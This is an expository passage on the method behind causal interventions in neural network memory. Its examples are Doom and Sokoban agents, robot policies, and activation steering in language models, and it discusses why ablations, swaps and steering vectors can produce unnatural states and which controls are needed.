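Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that it is hard to avoid creating unnatural vectors when replacing parts of one vector with parts of another. If natural vectors fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a vector $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. With enough replacements, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In their tests on language models, adding an average difference, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and swapping a learned set of directions all produced vectors that differed measurably from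 natural ones.

An unnatural vector is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it can mislead if it activates a connection that never operates in normal play. If some part of the network responded only to "item seen" values above 1.2, the copied value of 1.375 would activate it and might change the agent's action. The experiment would then seem to show that the agent uses unit A in this way, although it never does so in an ordinary episode. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their interventions to stay closer to natural vectors, which they describe as an initial step.

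| Change to the memory | What it removes | Unnatural state it can create |
|---|---|---|
| One unit set to zero | the unit's information | a value the unit never takes, or one with a meaning of its own |
| One unit set to its mean | its variation | a flag stuck between its two settings |
| One unit copied from another episode | its link to this episode | a combination of values that never occur together |
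| Whole vector swapped | what is specific to this episode | a normal memory that contradicts the current view |
| Memory cleared | the whole past | a start-of-episode memory in the middle of an episode |
| Memory frozen | everything after one step | a memory that falls further and further behind |
| Push along a direction | nothing, since it adds a value | a vector far outside the normal range |

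In an LSTM, swapping only the hidden state isn't enough, because the old cell state will restore much of what the researcher replaced.

If the researcher overwrites a unit only once, the next update may rebuild its old value from other units or from the image. Overwriting it at every step prevents this but makes the agent play unnaturally for longer.

Clearing a memory can also help an agent. Wang and colleagues studied the transformer agent that condenses its past into a few summary tokens. One variant got steadily worse at a maze it kept repeating, until it did worse than a version without memory. The decline disappeared when they cleared its memory at every attempt. The memory carried between attempts therefore caused the decline, though this test doesn't show what was wrong with it.

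### After the first changed action

Suppose a researcher zeroes a unit at step 100 and the agent turns left instead of right. From step 101 on, the agent sees different images, so its memory and actions would differ from the original episode even if the unit had no further influence. Comparing the two episodes at step 150 therefore can't separate the unit's own effect from that of the new surroundings.

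The immediate effect is free of this problem. The researcher gives the frozen agent the same observation with the original and the changed memory, and measures how much probability moves between actions:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p_{\text{changed}}(a) - p_{\text{original}}(a)\right|$$

If the probability of left falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the probability of right rises from 0.2 to 0.4, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The greedy Doom agent would still turn left, so counting only changed actions would miss the effect. To catch delayed effects like unit F's, the researcher can feed both copies the images from the original episode and compute $\Delta$ at every later step. This stops being realistic once the changed copy would have acted differently, because the images after that point no longer show the results of the actions it would have chosen.

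To find out whether the change matters for the task, the researcher lets both copies play on and compares their outcomes over many seeds, with the same layout and starting point for each pair. Pairing removes much of the variation between easy and hard layouts. It can fail if the game draws a new random number whenever something happens, such as a pick-up, because the two copies will then get different random events for the rest of the episode. Drawing all random events before the episode starts avoids this.

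Splitting one running episode into several copies gives an even closer comparison. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes such an experiment on agents that keep their memory in text files. The researchers copied each run at the point where the agent first had to rely on its files, then continued the copies with the original files, blank files, or files from another task. Blank files lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and files from another task lowered it by 11.5.

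*SReWAM* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a robot policy. The researchers reset the simulator to a saved moment and let the policy continue with its own memory, a cleared memory, or a memory from another episode of the same task. They also ran copies with identical memories to check that restoring the simulator didn't change the outcome. The policy did best with its own memory in all four groups of tasks, but the researchers call the evidence exploratory and did not establish statistical significance.

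Even a large immediate change in the agent's action doesn't show that the memory guides it to the right choice. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. They made pairs of histories that began at different trays but ended with exactly the same camera images, robot position and instruction. Then they ran the frozen policy with the memory from each history, using the same random numbers.

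Changing the memory changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs, but both memories led to the correct tray under every random seed in only 20 of them. At one decision in another task, the movement always changed, but both memories led the robot to the same target. A test that measured only whether the action changed would have given the memory a perfect score in both tasks.

The same policy had returned the block in 20 out of 20 ordinary episodes. This may be because the robot replans as it moves and can recover from a bad first movement. The constructed pairs may also be more ambiguous than most ordinary episodes, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often such situations arise. The policy stores its past in an explicit memory bank, but the same test would work on a recurrent agent. In a T-maze, a researcher would swap the memories of agents that had seen opposite cues and count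 how often each agent turned the way the other's cue indicated.

### Half of a Doom agent's memory

Jaunet and colleagues tested whether an agent trained on Doom's health gathering task needed all 512 units of its memory. They ranked the units by activation, multiplied the less active half by zero and compared the results with those of the full memory, averaging each over 100 episodes:

| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs taken | Poison taken | Health |
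|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 units | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Most active 256 units | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

They suggest that at least 256 units may not be essential. The result is compatible with this, but it doesn't show that ranking by activation found the units that matter. To show that, the experiment would also have to test agents that keep a random half of the memory. If those agents also survived about 494 steps, the memory would have more units than the agent needs, and ranking them would be no better than choosing at random.

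The experiment also needs a run with only the discarded half. If every unit in one half has a duplicate in the other, removing either half does no harm, but the agent still needs one of them. A run with the whole memory cleared at every step would show how much the task depends on memory, since an agent that can see the next health pack may survive well without remembering anything.

Zeroing also favours the half that Jaunet and colleagues kept, because it barely changes units with low activation but would change highly active units much more. Replacing the removed units with their mean activations would compare different halves more fairly.

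The small difference in survival is also hard to interpret. If these episodes had a limit of 525 steps, as they did in the item task, the agent fell short of it by an average of 21 steps with the full memory and 31 steps with half of it. If each early death shortened an episode by 260 steps, those averages would correspond to about 8 deaths in 100 episodes with the full memory and 12 with half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jaunet and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell whether halving the memory reduced survival.

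### Swapping the memory of a robot's planner

*MemJev*, from November 2026, reports several interventions on one recurrent memory. A vision-language model chooses a robot's next subgoal, such as which of several identical cups to lift, and a separate frozen policy carries out the movement. The model receives the last eight camera frames directly. Information from earlier frames can affect its decision only through a fixed-size recurrent state.

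The model was trained on multiple-choice questions made from 1,600 demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Some questions asked about events that were no longer visible, so the model had to keep past events in its state to answer well. An agent trained only on reward might store much less.

In the swap test, the researchers replaced the state before every decision with one from the corresponding point in another episode of the same task. Average success fell from 57.3% to 36.6%. In the other tests, they left out the frames recorded while the robot was acting, left out the demonstration video shown at the start, or cleared the state and rebuilt it from the last eight frames. The results varied widely between four groups of tasks: counting repetitions, following hidden objects, identifying objects from earlier events, and imitating a demonstration.

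| State | Average | Counting | Hidden objects | Earlier events | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Swapped | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Frozen after the demonstration | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Without the demonstration | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| Cleared and rebuilt | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Each intervention had a single run of 800 episodes. In the matching run with the unchanged state, the robot succeeded in 56.9% of episodes. When the same episodes are compared across the two runs, 187 succeeded only with the robot's own memory and 25 only with the swapped one. If the swap made no difference, those 212 episodes would split about evenly, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

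The effect of a swap depends on what the two episodes have in common. In counting tasks, a frozen state never registers the robot's own repetitions, but a state from the corresponding point of another episode may contain a similar count, which could be why swapping did less damage than freezing. For questions about earlier events, swapping replaces the right demonstration with one from another episode, while freezing keeps it.

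Clearing the state probably disrupted the model as well as removing information. A version that the researchers trained without recurrent memory from the start reached 38.2% with the same eight frames, 11 points above the model whose state they cleared. This version may have learned to make better use of recent frames, so the 11-point gap is only a rough measure of the disruption. Still, the full 30-point drop probably overstates how much the task depends on the distant past.

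### A Sokoban agent that stores its plan

Researchers have taken this kind of analysis furthest with the Sokoban agent. Each level has four boxes, which the agent can push but not pull, so a single push against a wall can make the level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Its memory lets it continue a calculation from one step to the next. It doesn't need memory to track hidden objects because it sees the whole board.

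Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear decoders on the agent's hidden and cell states. The most useful decoder predicted, for every square of the board, which direction a box would next move from that square. It identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The researchers call this information a plan because the order and direction of pushes contain most of what is needed to solve a level.

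Next, they edited the memory to change the decoder's output. If $p$ is the decoder's list of weights for "up", the score for "up" is $p \cdot h$. The smallest change to the memory that raises this score to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\; p$$

With $\alpha = 30$ and a score of 5, the edit raises the score by 25. If the score is already above 30, the memory stays as it is. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent followed the edited direction:

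| What the decoder predicts | F1 score | Edits followed, average | At least one of the alternatives followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Editing the plan for a box changed the agent's behaviour about half the time (49.3%). Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the edits seemed to fail when following them would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate to 82.5%. The rise only weakly supports their explanation, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time, whatever the reason for the failures.

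The decoder for the agent's own direction was fairly accurate, but editing the memory along it had very little effect. One possible reason is that a direction that works for reading a variable may not work for changing it. In the earlier example, unit A equals health plus elapsed time and unit B equals elapsed time, so the decoder for health computes A − B. To raise the decoded health by 1, the formula adds 0.5 to A and subtracts 0.5 from B, which also lowers the encoded elapsed time by 0.5. A real rise in health would add 1 to A and leave B unchanged.

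When the researchers stopped pushing the agent toward a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They had edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. The agent may have used this leftover information as well as new planning to recover.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about an agent with the same design. They also used decoders to find the agent's plans and, in tests on 200 handmade levels, changed its behaviour by editing those plans. The plans appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

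### Pacing to gain time

The Sokoban agent solves more levels if it can update its memory several times before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the opening image without carrying out any actions, and six such "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. The decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during these steps. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

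The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They suspected that circling gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times outside cycles. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The faster improvement isn't strong evidence by itself, because a worse plan has more room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the two rates are almost the same, at about 2.0% and 1.9% per step.

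The interventions are more convincing. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start, during which it stands still, eliminated about 75% of early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps. If the walking itself had served a purpose, such as moving the agent to a better position, standing still should not have replaced it so well.

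They also trained new agents that could wait in place for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more and paced less, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained, and those may be accidental.

### How the network builds the plan

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* left open how the plan arises. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* answers much of this by examining the channels without decoders. The researchers labelled 59 of the agent's 96 channels as path channels because their activity on a square indicates where a box or the agent will go from there. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next action, or have no clear meaning.

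To test these labels, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels. This removed what the channel had carried over from earlier steps but kept its activity closer to normal than a permanent zero would:

| Channels without carried-over information | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
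| 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% |

The last row is the kind of control that the Doom experiment lacked. It shows that removing the path channels matters more than removing the same number of other channels. The 10.5% fall shows that the other channels are also useful.

Editing individual channels worked better than editing along the decoders' directions. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's movement and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. The researchers attribute the difference to the decoders, which also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Channels that hold the next action had the highest scores, up to 99.7%, but they lie just before the output, so changing them shows how the agent converts a plan into an action and gives little evidence about where the plan came from.

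The plan grows from both ends. Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the sixth. The image first activates the "push right" channel near the box, on square 1, and near the target, on square 5. The network's weights then extend the activity one square at a time, forward to square 2 and backward to square 4, until the two segments meet at square 3. Other weights allow the path to turn, but they are weaker, so the path tends to continue straight where it can.

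Walls produce negative activity. The same weights spread this activity back along the path and erase the last few moves, which lets another route develop. In tests on 512 levels, the researchers made the negative values positive. This prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves and in 48.9% for those that represent moves in the near future.

If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only one stays active. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Channels for distant moves aren't involved in this suppression, so the network can store a later push across a square while an earlier box still has to cross it in another direction.

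To test how the network chooses between paths, the researchers placed two unfinished paths in its starting memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The agent usually finds short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

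This also bears on whether the agent searches among plans. Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later study found competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them. But the strength of a path doesn't reflect the penalty for its steps, so this mechanism differs from comparing expected rewards.

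The researchers also used the explanation to fix a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, activity faded before the two ends of a path could meet. The original network failed on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the path by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. On a different level of 40 by 40 squares, a factor of 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop.

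Four other networks with the same design, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and connections. But the explanation doesn't account for how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. A path is easy to recognise in this agent's memory because the memory is laid out like the board. The Doom agent's 128 units have no such layout, so a plan in its memory would be much harder to find.

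### Steering with states the model never reaches

Pushing a memory along a direction, often called steering, can change what an agent does without changing the information it uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that large edits could destabilise the Sokoban agent and cause random actions. A large push is more misleading when it produces exactly the behaviour the researcher wanted.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied this in language models. They gave the models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. Adding a steering vector at one layer made the models favour the correct answer again. The researchers then asked whether the vector had recreated the internal state that correct examples produce. They scored each change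 by its effect relative to copying the state from correct examples into that layer and all later ones:

| Change to the internal state | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length had larger effects (0.61 to 0.67) than the intended one, and a random direction had an effect of 0.175. Someone who tested only the intended vector might have concluded that it was Qwen's representation of the task.

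The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The natural state at one layer may also have failed because the models spread the relevant information over several layers and words. A recurrent agent is simpler because it carries everything from the past in its memory vector, so swapping the whole vector replaces all of that information.

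Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did change the information a model computes from. They trained models to track a hidden bit through a series of moves and to write down the state after each one. Then they changed the internal representation of a written state without changing the text. The next state the model wrote followed from the edited bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed as the rules required, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model toward one particular answer.

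The Doom item task allows a similar test. A researcher could take an agent that has collected nothing and edit its memory to indicate that it has collected the green armour. If the agent uses that information, it should approach the red armour when it comes into view, keep avoiding the soul-sphere, and search when it sees neither. An edit that only made the agent more likely to walk forward would also send it toward the soul-sphere.

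The edit should start at its natural size, which is the length of the average difference between memory vectors before and after the pick-up. In a GRU with 128 units, each between −1 and 1, memory vectors can be at most $2\sqrt{128} \approx 22.6$ apart. If the natural size is 1.5, an edit 77 times as long would have a length of about 116 and put the memory in a state the agent could never reach by playing.
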